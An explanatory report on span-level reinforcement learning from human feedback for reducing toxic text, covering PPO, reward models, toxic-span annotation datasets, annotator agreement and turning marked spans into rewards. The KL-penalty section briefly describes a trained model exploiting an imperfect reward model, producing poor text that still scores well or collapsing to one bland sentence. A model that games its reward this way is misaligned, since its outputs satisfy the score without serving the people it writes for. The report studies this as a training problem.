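# Span-level reinforcement learning from human feedback for reducing toxic text in language models

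## What are RLHF, toxic text and a span?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of text. Usually, the model writes a complete output, a second model gives it a single score, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Span-level RLHF scores each span of the output, such as a sentence or phrase, separately. Researchers have applied it to factual errors, irrelevant or repetitive passages, and toxicity, which roughly means text that readers find rude, disrespectful or hateful.

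### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) puts the average token at about three quarters of a word for OpenAI's ChatGPT. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

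Suppose a model has written this:

> The bus was late again. The driver is an idiot. We got home by nine.

If every word and every full stop is one token, the output has 18 tokens, and "idiot" is token 11.

Reinforcement learning works on problems that consist of states, actions and rewards, and text generation can be described this way. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. Just before token 11, the state is the prompt plus "The bus was late again. The driver is an", and "idiot" is one of many thousands of available actions. A reward is a number that follows an action, and it can be zero at most steps. The policy, the rule that gives each action its probability in each state, is the language model itself.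 Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the expected sum of rewards over the whole output. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

### Ordinary RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Most later work starts from this method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. Then, for each of a large set of prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36.

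The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns one number, R(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred output y⁺ to output y⁻, the training loss is

−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred output's score climbs above the other's. The gap between the two scores works as a prediction: a gap of zero means that a labeler is equally likely to prefer either output, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Nor is there a single human verdict for the reward model to recover. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

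The last stage is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) still describe PPO as the canonical choice for RLHF. The policy first generates outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that turned out worse, and the cycle repeats with a new batch. The expectation comes from another network, the value model, which estimates from a partial text how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the estimated difference between outcome and expectation. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount at once.

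The reward model judges finished outputs, so its number arrives only at the end. For an output of T tokens, the reward at token t is

rₜ = R(x, y) if t = T, and rₜ = 0 if t < T.

This is the whole-output reward. In the bus example, the reward is zero for tokens 1 to 17, and the entire score is assigned to token 18, the full stop after "nine". The word "idiot" may be the reason the score is low, but it has no score of its own. Training has to account for its effect indirectly, through the value model's estimates. The problem of working out how much each token contributed to the score is called credit assignment.

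In practice one more term joins the reward, and this one applies at every token. It compares the policy π with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, π₀, and subtracts

β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

where aₜ is the token, sₜ is the text before it, and β sets the strength. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the original gave 0.1, the charge is β times the logarithm of 4, or about 1.39β. A token that has become less likely earns a small refund, but averaged over the policy's own choices the charge is never negative. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

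The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard for its score produces badly written text that still scores well. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that the model's writing loses coherence without the penalty. Brown and colleagues add that the model may collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. For example, if only toxicity is scored, a policy that answered every prompt with the same bland sentence would get an excellent score.

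### What counts as toxic, and who decides

Most of these experiments rely on a definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the conversation. Read literally, this requires both rudeness and a likely departure. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people who rated Jigsaw's training comments were told to accept either one alone. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. For example, "The driver is an idiot" is mildly toxic but isn't hate speech.

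Jigsaw has offered its toxicity classifier for free through Perspective API since 2017. The API takes a short text, without the surrounding conversation, and returns a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists the service's last day as December 31, 2026.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the usual test set. Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 sentences taken from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5. A language model continues each prompt several times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The main figure reported is usually the average maximum toxicity, which is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts. With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model,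 reached 0.51 on the non-toxic prompts.

Contractors ranked InstructGPT's own outputs, and toxicity was one of many things they considered. Ouyang and colleagues later tested the model on RealToxicityPrompts and found that, with an instruction to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Work on reducing toxicity often uses a toxicity classifier as the reward model instead of collecting rankings. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained their reward model on about 1.8 million human-rated comments, then used it to fine-tune a small GPT-2, giving the reward after the last word. Wu and colleagues used Perspective itself as the reward model. Their whole-output reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, so a non-toxic text gets a reward close to 1.

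The human feedback in these experiments therefore comes from raters who had earlier judged comments that other people posted online. For one Jigsaw dataset, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 people rated each comment, and that the aim was to predict how likely a person is to find a comment toxic. Nobody rates the language model's writing during training, and Wu and colleagues note that Perspective had not been trained on their model's outputs. However, a classifier can score any piece of text, including a half-written output, so a researcher can score each sentence without hiring anyone to label it.

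### Spans, and what "span-level" can describe

A span is any run of consecutive tokens in an output. In the bus example, "an idiot" is a span (tokens 10 and 11), and so is "driver is an idiot". Spans can overlap and can leave most of the text uncovered, whereas segments divide the whole output so that every token belongs to exactly one. Cutting the 18-token output after each full stop gives three segments of six tokens.

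"Span-level" can describe the human label, the reward or the action. A label is span-level when a person marks the toxic part of a text, such as "an idiot". Rewards are span-level when each piece of the output gets its own. For example, if an output has three six-token sentences and each sentence's reward is placed on its last token, tokens 6, 12 and 18 have rewards and the other 15 have none (ignoring the KL penalty). An action is span-level when the algorithm treats a run of tokens, such as "The driver is an idiot.", as a single choice with a single advantage.

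A method can have span-level labels, rewards or actions without having the other two. The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues uses span-level rewards but no span-level labels. Perspective scores the text as it grows, and the reward for each sentence depends on how much that sentence changes the score. PPO still treats every token as a separate action. In the paper's question-answering experiment, workers marked the faulty spans by hand, but they rarely agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, so the rewards were assigned to sentences and parts of sentences instead of the marked spans.

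Chai and colleagues do the reverse, using spans only for the action, while people compare and the reward model scores whole outputs. Their model still emits tokens one by one, but PPO multiplies the probabilities of a run of tokens and updates the run as a unit. The method is ordinary token-level RLHF when each run is one token, and a contextual bandit, with a single choice per prompt, when one run covers the whole output.

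In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) learn a reward for each short segment from comparisons of whole outputs. They call each segment an action, but they divide its reward evenly among its tokens and pass these token rewards to an off-the-shelf PPO program, which normally treats each token as an action.

| Work | What people judged | What earns a reward | What the algorithm treats as one choice |
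|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Whole outputs | Whole output | Token |
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Whole comments from the web | Sentence | Token |
| Wu and colleagues, question answering | Spans with errors | Part-sentence, sentence or whole output, by type of error | Token |
| Yin and colleagues | Whole outputs | Segment | Token, in practice |
| Chai and colleagues | Whole outputs | Whole output | Run of tokens |

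Whether an action is one token or the whole output is partly a choice of description. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit, which treats the whole output as one action, although PPO works on it token by token. Brown and colleagues show that the two descriptions set the same goal when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The descriptions can still favour different algorithms. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that if the only real reward comes at the end, an algorithm may as well treat the whole output as one action. In their tests against reference texts from the datasets, a simpler method based roughly on this idea had a win rate 3 to 20 percentage points higher than PPO's. A span-level reward supplies real rewards before the end, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply.

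A mismatch between reward and action can also cause problems. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines this mismatch. The model chooses one token at a time, but the score covers a longer stretch of text, so harmless tokens in a bad stretch get the same low score as the offending ones. In the bus example, a low score for the second sentence applies to "The driver is" as well as to "idiot".

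The literature doesn't use "span" consistently. Gehman and colleagues use it for an entire generated continuation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, lists levels from episode to turn to segment to token, with no separate level for a span that someone has picked out of the text. From here on, this report specifies whether "span-level" describes a label, a reward or an action, and uses "span-level RLHF" to mean RLHF with span-level rewards, whether or not the labels and actions are also span-level.

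## Why tell the model which part of its text was toxic?

The case for span-level toxicity rewards goes roughly like this:

1. The toxicity of a text often sits in a few of its words.
2. A single score for the whole output blames or praises every token alike.
3. So a model learns faster if the reward shows where the fault is.

### How much of a toxic text is toxic?

People who mark the toxic part of an online comment usually mark very little of it. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) started from about 11,000 comments that earlier raters had called toxic. Three new annotators highlighted the toxic words in each comment, and the researchers kept whatever at least two of them had highlighted. In the vast majority of comments, the kept words made up less than 20% of the text. The average comment was 208 characters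 long, and the average unbroken toxic stretch was 7 characters, about one word.

The toxic share is similarly small in other datasets. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 13.2% for a 2021 competition dataset built on the same collection of comments, and 15.7% for posts from Twitter and Gab. In Urdu, *MUTEX* (2026) reports that most posts have under 30% of their tokens marked as toxic, or at most two tokens in a post of average length.

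Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, relabelled about 11,500 texts, some of them machine-generated. The median toxic span is one word, yet in 33% of the texts with a marked span, the span is the entire sentence. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many of those sentences were very short or the length count left them out. Still, annotators seem to have found nothing narrower than the sentence to mark in a good share of toxic texts, which complicates the case for telling the model which part was toxic.

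### Cases where the location is unclear

An insult carried by one word is the easy case for a span-level reward, which works well whether the span is the word or the sentence. For example, annotators in the study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues marked only "idiots" in "What if his opinion is that most other commenters are idiots?"

A quoted slur is harder, because it contains an offensive word but marking that word as toxic is a mistake. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that repeat a hateful claim to reject it. For example, one person writes that feminism is a divisive force in society, and another repeats the phrase while disputing it. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of such replies (±7.5 points), and GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9%.

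Reclaimed words, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use, cause the same problem. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on a dataset of harmless examples of queer slang. One flagged 8% of the examples and the other 31%, and both gave their highest toxicity scores to examples with reclaimed slurs. Span-level rewards don't fix these errors, and if they speed up learning, the model also learns faster to avoid the word in every use. A wider span can help when the rest of the sentence shows that the word is a quotation, but whether a reclaimed slur is harmless may depend on who is speaking, which the text often doesn't reveal.

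Some toxic sentences contain no offensive word. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of a comment complaining about "all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", in which the annotators agreed on no toxic span. About 5,000 of the 11,000 comments had no agreed span. That figure overstates how often toxicity can't be tied to specific words, since some annotators marked spans that the others didn't, and some thought the comment wasn't toxic. When five annotators re-rated a sample of 87 comments, a majority found only 51 of them toxic. In the competition dataset, Schouten and colleagues report that 6.1% of toxic training comments and 19.7% of toxic test comments have no span.

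A sentence-level reward can help with an implied stereotype if the classifier recognises it, whereas a reward for a marked word or phrase can't. This can work even when only two sentences together imply the stereotype, as in "A family from Portland moved in next door. We have started locking the shed." Wu and colleagues score the text as it grows, so a good classifier's score would change when the second sentence is added. The reward would then be assigned to the second sentence, although the insult depends on both.

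The last case is a reply that is toxic only because of the prompt. If a user asks whether the neighbours deserve a beating, "Yes, obviously" endorses violence, though neither word is toxic by itself. In the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, Perspective receives the model's output without the prompt, so neither a whole-output reward nor a sentence-level one can detect this. The solution is to give the scorer more text, which finer spans don't do. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) give both the prompt and the output to a second language model that picks out the toxic parts, though in this example the toxic span would still be the whole reply.

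### Does a single score treat every token alike?

For some training algorithms, it does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update for REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, as

(R(x, y) − b(x)) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

where R is the score of the whole output and b is a baseline, such as the average score of recent outputs. Each term in the sum is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make token yₜ more likely. The factor in front is the same for all of them. If the bus output from the previous section scores 0.5 against a baseline of 0.8, each of its 18 tokens gets the factor −0.3, "late" and "nine" as much as "idiot". Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, point out that GRPO, a popular method that compares several outputs to the same prompt, also gives uniform credit to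 the entire output.

PPO is different, thanks to its value model. In its simplest form, the advantage of token t is

Aₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the value estimate before the token and V(sₜ₊₁) the estimate after it. Suppose the value model expects a final score of 0.8 after "The driver is an" and 0.5 once "idiot" follows. Then "idiot" has an advantage of −0.3, although its own reward is zero, and a token that leaves the estimate unchanged has an advantage of zero. With an accurate value model, PPO can locate the fault from a whole-output reward alone.

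Blaming every word equally is still correct on average. "Late" appears in outputs with insults and in outputs without them, so over enough samples the undeserved changes to its probability cancel out. But a single score adds noise, so the practical question is how many outputs training needs to average it out.

### How much noise do the other sentences add?

When training uses one penalty for a whole output, most of the variation in that penalty can come from sentences other than the one being judged. Suppose an output has three sentences, each independently toxic with probability 0.2, and the penalty is the number of toxic sentences. Each sentence contributes a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and because the sentences are independent, these add up to 0.48. The first and third sentences contribute 0.32 of this, so two thirds of the variation in the penalty has nothing to do with the second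 sentence. For n sentences, the share from the others is (n − 1)/n, or nine tenths when n is ten.

A toxic second sentence raises the penalty by 1, regardless of the output's length. The other sentences add noise to the penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.57 in three-sentence outputs and 1.2 in ten-sentence outputs. Measuring the second sentence's effect equally well therefore takes 4.5 times as many ten-sentence outputs as three-sentence ones. If each sentence had its own penalty and its tokens were trained only on that penalty, the other sentences would add no noise, however many there were.

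Moving the rewards to the sentence ends removes only half of the noise from other sentences' rewards, averaged over all positions. PPO normally credits a token with the rewards that come after it, since the token may have caused them. In a three-sentence text, the second sentence is therefore free of noise from the first but not from the third. Removing the rest of the noise requires a value model or a discount on later rewards.

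The later rewards are worth keeping because real sentences aren't independent. Suppose that after a toxic first sentence, each later sentence is toxic with probability 0.6, and after a clean one with probability 0.1. Every sentence is still toxic 20% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2). But a toxic opening now adds 2 to the expected penalty, 1 for itself and 0.5 for each of the two later sentences. A reward based only on the opening's own words would miss half the damage, while the whole-output penalty includes all of it. Noise is also less of a problem, because only about 27% of the penalty's variance is now unrelated to the first sentence, down from two thirds.

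Within a sentence, too, the toxic words can come after the choice that led to them. In "The driver is an idiot", an annotator would mark "idiot", but an insult may already be likely by the time the model has written "The driver is an".

### Does theory predict faster learning?

The answer depends on the kind of feedback the model gets. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that acts for H steps, divided into m equal segments, and gets feedback at the end of each one. The paper measures regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy.

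In one version, the feedback is a yes-or-no verdict, and a higher total reward in the segment makes a yes more likely. The bound on regret then contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where r is the largest possible reward for a step. If H·r is 6, this factor is about 20 with one segment and 2.7 with three. It falls because shorter segments have smaller total rewards, so their verdicts vary more. A very good or very bad segment gets the same verdict almost every time, so changing one action in it rarely changes the feedback.

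In the other version, the feedback is the segment's total reward plus some noise, and extra segments barely help. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast in problems with far more states.

This seems to conflict with the variance example, whose penalty is a total. The difference is that Du and colleagues use algorithms that work out the reward of each kind of step from many totals, much as one solves simultaneous equations, while PPO does not do this explicitly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a similar conclusion for learning from a fixed dataset. If the data cover the relevant situations well enough, whole-output rewards are statistically no harder to learn from than step-by-step ones, up to polynomial factors in the length. They suspect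 that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms.

Polynomial factors can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that when a learner must find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, step-by-step feedback reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n, where n is the number of steps. This factor is about 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100.

A toxicity classifier's score falls between the two kinds of feedback. It carries more information than a verdict because it is graded, but it can't go above 1, so another insult in an already very toxic text hardly raises it.

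### Does it matter for short outputs?

Marking the toxic part may not help much when outputs are short. In a two-sentence output, only half the variance in the example comes from the rest of the text, and a value model may be able to handle that. Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that assigning credit to parts of an output is worthwhile even in ordinary RLHF. They compared a method that learns a value estimate for every partial text with one that treats the whole output as a single action and subtracts a running average. The simpler method did as well or slightly better, with win rates of 70.7% against 70.4% on summaries, and 37.9% against 36.4% and 55.3% against 52.3% in two dialogue comparisons. Changing PPO's settings to reduce variance at the expense of some bias made its results worse. They think this is because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each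 step, which makes the updates less noisy than one would expect with such a large vocabulary. However, they did not test toxicity rewards or rewards given before the end of the output.

But PPO's value model can be unreliable on longer and harder outputs. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested it on mathematical reasoning by running 256 continuations from each intermediate step and measuring how often they succeeded. The value model looked well trained by the standard measure, but it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of the solution. Replacing it with averages over nine sampled continuations matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as one-ninth of the training steps.

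Better credit assignment can speed up learning, but VinePPO improves it without any span-level reward. Manvi and colleagues do the same by showing the value model other outputs to the same prompt along with their scores. Toxicity is probably easier for a value model to judge than mathematics, since an insult is visible as soon as it is written, while an algebra mistake may not be. But a toxicity classifier can score partial text directly, so there is less reason to train a value model to do this from final scores.

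Outputs in the GPT-2 experiment by Wu and colleagues were short, at most 48 tokens, but toxicity still fell faster with sentence-level rewards. They suggest as "one explanation" that these rewards show where the toxic content is. The model they used to estimate values may also have contributed, because limited memory led them to use a smaller one than the model they were training. A weak value model would be worse at working out which parts of the text affected the reward, which would leave more room for sentence-level rewards to help.

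## Who marks toxic spans, and do they agree?

People can highlight the toxic parts of a text, and a classifier trained on their highlights can then score new text. Most of the texts highlighted so far are comments and social media posts, not outputs of the language model to be trained.

### What annotators mark

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 91 teams tried to locate the toxic words in online comments. The organisers built the data much as Pavlopoulos and colleagues did in their 2022 study. New raters highlighted the toxic words in comments that earlier raters had called toxic, and the organisers kept every character that a majority highlighted. The raters decided how long each highlight should be. If they thought a comment wasn't toxic, or that all of it should be marked, they ticked a box instead. The organisers planned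 to have seven raters per comment, but some comments had only two.

Suppose three people mark the bus example from the first section. One highlights "idiot", another "an idiot" and the third "driver is an idiot". Under the majority rule, the toxic span is "an idiot", because at least two people highlighted every character in it. If they had each highlighted a different word, no character would have a majority and the comment would have no toxic span.

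The trial and training sets together contain 8,629 comments, and the test set contains another 2,000. Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, report that 8,101 of the 8,629 have at least one marked span. The average comment is 35 words long and the average span is 2.29 words, although the longest span is 176 words.

Some of the marked spans have the wrong boundaries. In a comment that begins "except for one thing they are liars", Salemi and colleagues found that the marked text was "r one th", which falls within "for one thing" and misses the insult. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, estimate that about 90% of the spans line up with word boundaries. The others have a space at one edge, cover a single stray character or cut off part of a word.

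In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers labelled about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. When most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that justified the label, which the paper calls a rationale. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts in the dataset average 23 tokens. This task differs slightly from marking toxic words, since a rationale can include the name of the group under attack. For example, "white" is among the three most common content words in the highlights for offensive posts. A reward built directly from these highlights could teach a model to avoid mentioning the group.

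For TRuST, Atil and colleagues had students label whether each text was toxic, which social group it targeted (from 24 options, including "none"), and which words made it toxic. They told the students to judge each text as if they belonged to the targeted group, but to label it non-toxic if they could easily read it as harmless. In one example from the instructions, "We need to ignore the needs of disabled people", the toxic word is "ignore". That word is harmless in most sentences, so a classifier trained on these spans has to learn from the context as well as the word.

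Models trained on one of these datasets do poorly on another. Schouten and colleagues trained the language model BERT to find toxic spans and measured F1, which combines the share of the model's highlights that are correct with the share of people's highlights that it finds. On toxic HateXplain posts, BERT scored 74.9 out of 100 after training on HateXplain but 42.7 after training on the competition data. On the competition's test comments, it scored 64.4 after training on the competition data and 25.7 after training on HateXplain. Some of the drop is probably because people write differently on different websites, but the annotators also answered different questions.

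### Measuring agreement on spans

Two people who highlight toxic words will agree about most of a text by default, because both leave most of it unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of tokens or characters on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had placed the same number of marks at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

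If one person marks "idiot" in the 18-token bus example and a second marks "an idiot", they agree on 17 tokens, or 94%. Chance alone would give 85%, so kappa is only 0.64. Kappa falls to 0.45 if the second person marks "is an idiot", and to 0.21 if the second person marks the whole sentence. Both people have found the same insult in every case, so people can agree completely about what is toxic and still have only a moderate kappa for spans.

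The competition organisers calculated kappa over the characters of each comment and averaged the results. They got 0.61 on 35 comments and more than 0.55 on every larger sample. Some of the disagreement is about whether a comment is toxic at all. On the 87 comments that five people marked for the 2022 study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the average kappa was 0.48 overall, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority found toxic, and 0.65 on the 31 that all five found toxic.

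Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and can count a near miss as partial agreement. Atil and colleagues report an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity, 0.66 for the target group and 0.55 for spans. Their span calculation gives partial credit when two annotators choose overlapping sets of words, so the alpha of 0.55 isn't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.55 in the 2022 study. Marking where the toxicity was doesn't seem to have been much harder for the students than deciding whether there was any, although only the span figure includes partial credit.

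For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for the label (hateful, offensive or normal), not for the highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.49 for the highlights and 0.42 for the label. The labels may also contain many mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. That is 17% of the 1,922 test posts, excluding any mistakes in posts where the classifier and the label agreed.

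### Why do some annotators agree more?

In *ToxiSpanSE*, Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) marked toxic spans in 3,757 code review comments and reached an alpha of 0.81. Agreement was probably this high partly because the comments are all about the same activity. The paper's examples are crude words about code, as in "Yeah that sucked". Marking "sucked" takes less background knowledge than deciding which words of a political comment imply a stereotype.

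But the procedures also differed. Two of the paper's authors marked the spans using a detailed rubric from earlier work, while the competition relied on crowd workers with short instructions. Sarker and colleagues also calculated agreement over all 84,951 tokens together instead of averaging over comments.

Other datasets reach similar agreement without being limited to a narrow domain. *MUTEX* reports an alpha of 0.81 for Urdu texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) collected word-level marks for hateful posts in English, Hindi and Telugu. Agreement was 61–80% in the initial rounds. The annotators then had extra guidance sessions and marked the data again, after which the overall kappa was 0.81 to 0.85. Careful training may therefore matter as much as the domain. However, annotators who agree after training have learned the same convention,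 and ordinary readers might still mark different words.

| Work | Texts | Who marked the spans | Statistic | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021 | Online comments | Crowd workers | Cohen's kappa | 0.61 on 35 comments, above 0.55 on larger samples |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2022 | Online comments | Crowd workers | Cohen's kappa | 0.48 to 0.65, depending on which comments count |
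| Mathew and colleagues | Twitter and Gab posts | Crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49, as given by Muscato and colleagues |
| Atil and colleagues | Posts, comments and machine-written text | Three trained students | Krippendorff's alpha with partial credit | 0.55 |
| Sarker and colleagues | Code review comments | Two of the authors | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 |
| *MUTEX* | Urdu posts, news and YouTube text | Human annotators | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 |
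| Rehman and colleagues | Posts in three languages | Three trained annotators per language | Fleiss' kappa (for more than two people) | 0.81 to 0.85 |

Researchers can keep disagreement in the data instead of trying to remove it. Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' marks, so in the three-person example "idiot" would start with a weight of 1, "an" with two thirds and "driver is" with one third. Muscato and colleagues argue that a majority vote discards real differences in judgement. They compared majority votes with graded marks by training classifiers to focus on the words people highlighted. For one type of classifier, graded marks raised the F1 against people's highlights from 65.1 to 68.1 on HateXplain, but lowered it from 74.5 to 65.5 on a Portuguese dataset. The Portuguese annotators agreed more with one another (an alpha of 0.62), so there was less disagreement to preserve.

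### Span feedback on a model's own answers

Wu and colleagues had people mark spans in a language model's own outputs, though for question answering, not toxicity. They chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification test. Each worker saw a question, some reference passages and one answer from the model, and looked for three types of fault:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text;
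- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support;
- missing information.

Workers highlighted a span for each irrelevant passage or factual error. The spans couldn't overlap, and workers didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant. Missing information has no location in the answer, so it counted against the answer as a whole.

The same workers also compared four answers to each question, which gives six pairs. Marking one answer and comparing four each took about 6 minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, and Wu and colleagues conclude that span feedback is no more expensive than preference feedback. This is true per question, but marking took four times as long per answer. The two tasks produced similar amounts of training data per question. Marking gave a little over five labelled parts of sentences, plus some labelled sentences, and comparing gave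 a little over five usable pairs.

To measure agreement, the researchers had two workers mark each of 300 answers. The workers' boundaries rarely matched, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text 83% of the time, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time. Unlike kappa, these percentages don't correct for chance. About half of the sub-sentences in the training data have the first kind of fault, so random marking would give about 50% agreement. The 83% figure therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66.

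Wu and colleagues therefore rounded the marked spans to whole sub-sentences or sentences. In the bus example, someone who marks "idiot" and someone who marks the whole sentence then agree, because both spans round to the second sentence. But the label no longer shows which words made the sentence toxic.

Rounding can also make a small mistake bigger, because a highlight that runs one word into the next sentence marks that whole sentence as faulty. Wu and colleagues discarded spans marked as irrelevant if they were shorter than five words, because these usually carried little information or came from very strict workers. In a toxicity dataset, the same filter would discard the typical span, which is a single word.

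### From marked spans to a reward model

The method Wu and colleagues used for faulty answers would also work for toxic spans. The following steps apply it to the bus example.

1. **Combine the marks.** Keep the characters that most annotators highlighted. If these spell "idiot", they are characters 41 to 45, counting from 0.
2. **Repair the boundaries.** Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs remove spaces from the edges of a span, drop single stray characters and extend partly marked words to whole words. Without this cleaning, the F1 of their span detector fell from 69.7 to 66.4.
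3. **Convert characters to tokens.** The software that splits text into tokens can record where each one starts and ends. A token is toxic if it overlaps the marked characters, so token 11 gets a 1 and the other 17 get a 0. A sentence-level reward can skip this step.
4. **Convert spans to segments.** Software splits the text into sentences, and Wu and colleagues split these again at commas and semicolons when they needed sub-sentences. A segment gets a 1 if any marked span overlaps it. The three sentences get 0, 1 and 0.
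5. **Train a classifier.** Insert a separator token before each segment and feed the whole text to a language model that reads in both directions. At the separator before segment j, a small added layer gives the probability pⱼ that the segment is faulty. With gⱼ as the label from step 4, the usual training loss is

   −Σⱼ [ gⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − gⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ]

If the classifier gives the three sentences probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.55. It would be zero if the probabilities matched the labels exactly. Wu and colleagues give the last token of each segment a reward of +1 if the classifier predicts no fault in that segment and −1 if it predicts one. In the bus example, tokens 6 and 18 get +1 and token 12 gets −1.

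The classifier takes the finished output as input, so a later sentence can affect the score of an earlier one. This doesn't happen in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where Perspective scores only the text written so far.

The resulting classifier for irrelevant text correctly labeled 69.6% of sub-sentences, well below the 83% agreement between two workers. The classifier for factual errors correctly labeled 77.8% of sentences. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole answers picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge a long answer more consistently when they look for one kind of fault at a time. But the percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show how much better a span-level reward is for training.

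### Human-marked toxic spans as a reward

The main toxicity experiments use Perspective or a second language model, rather than human annotators, to score or locate toxic spans. It is unclear whether any published reinforcement learning study uses human-marked toxic spans as the reward.

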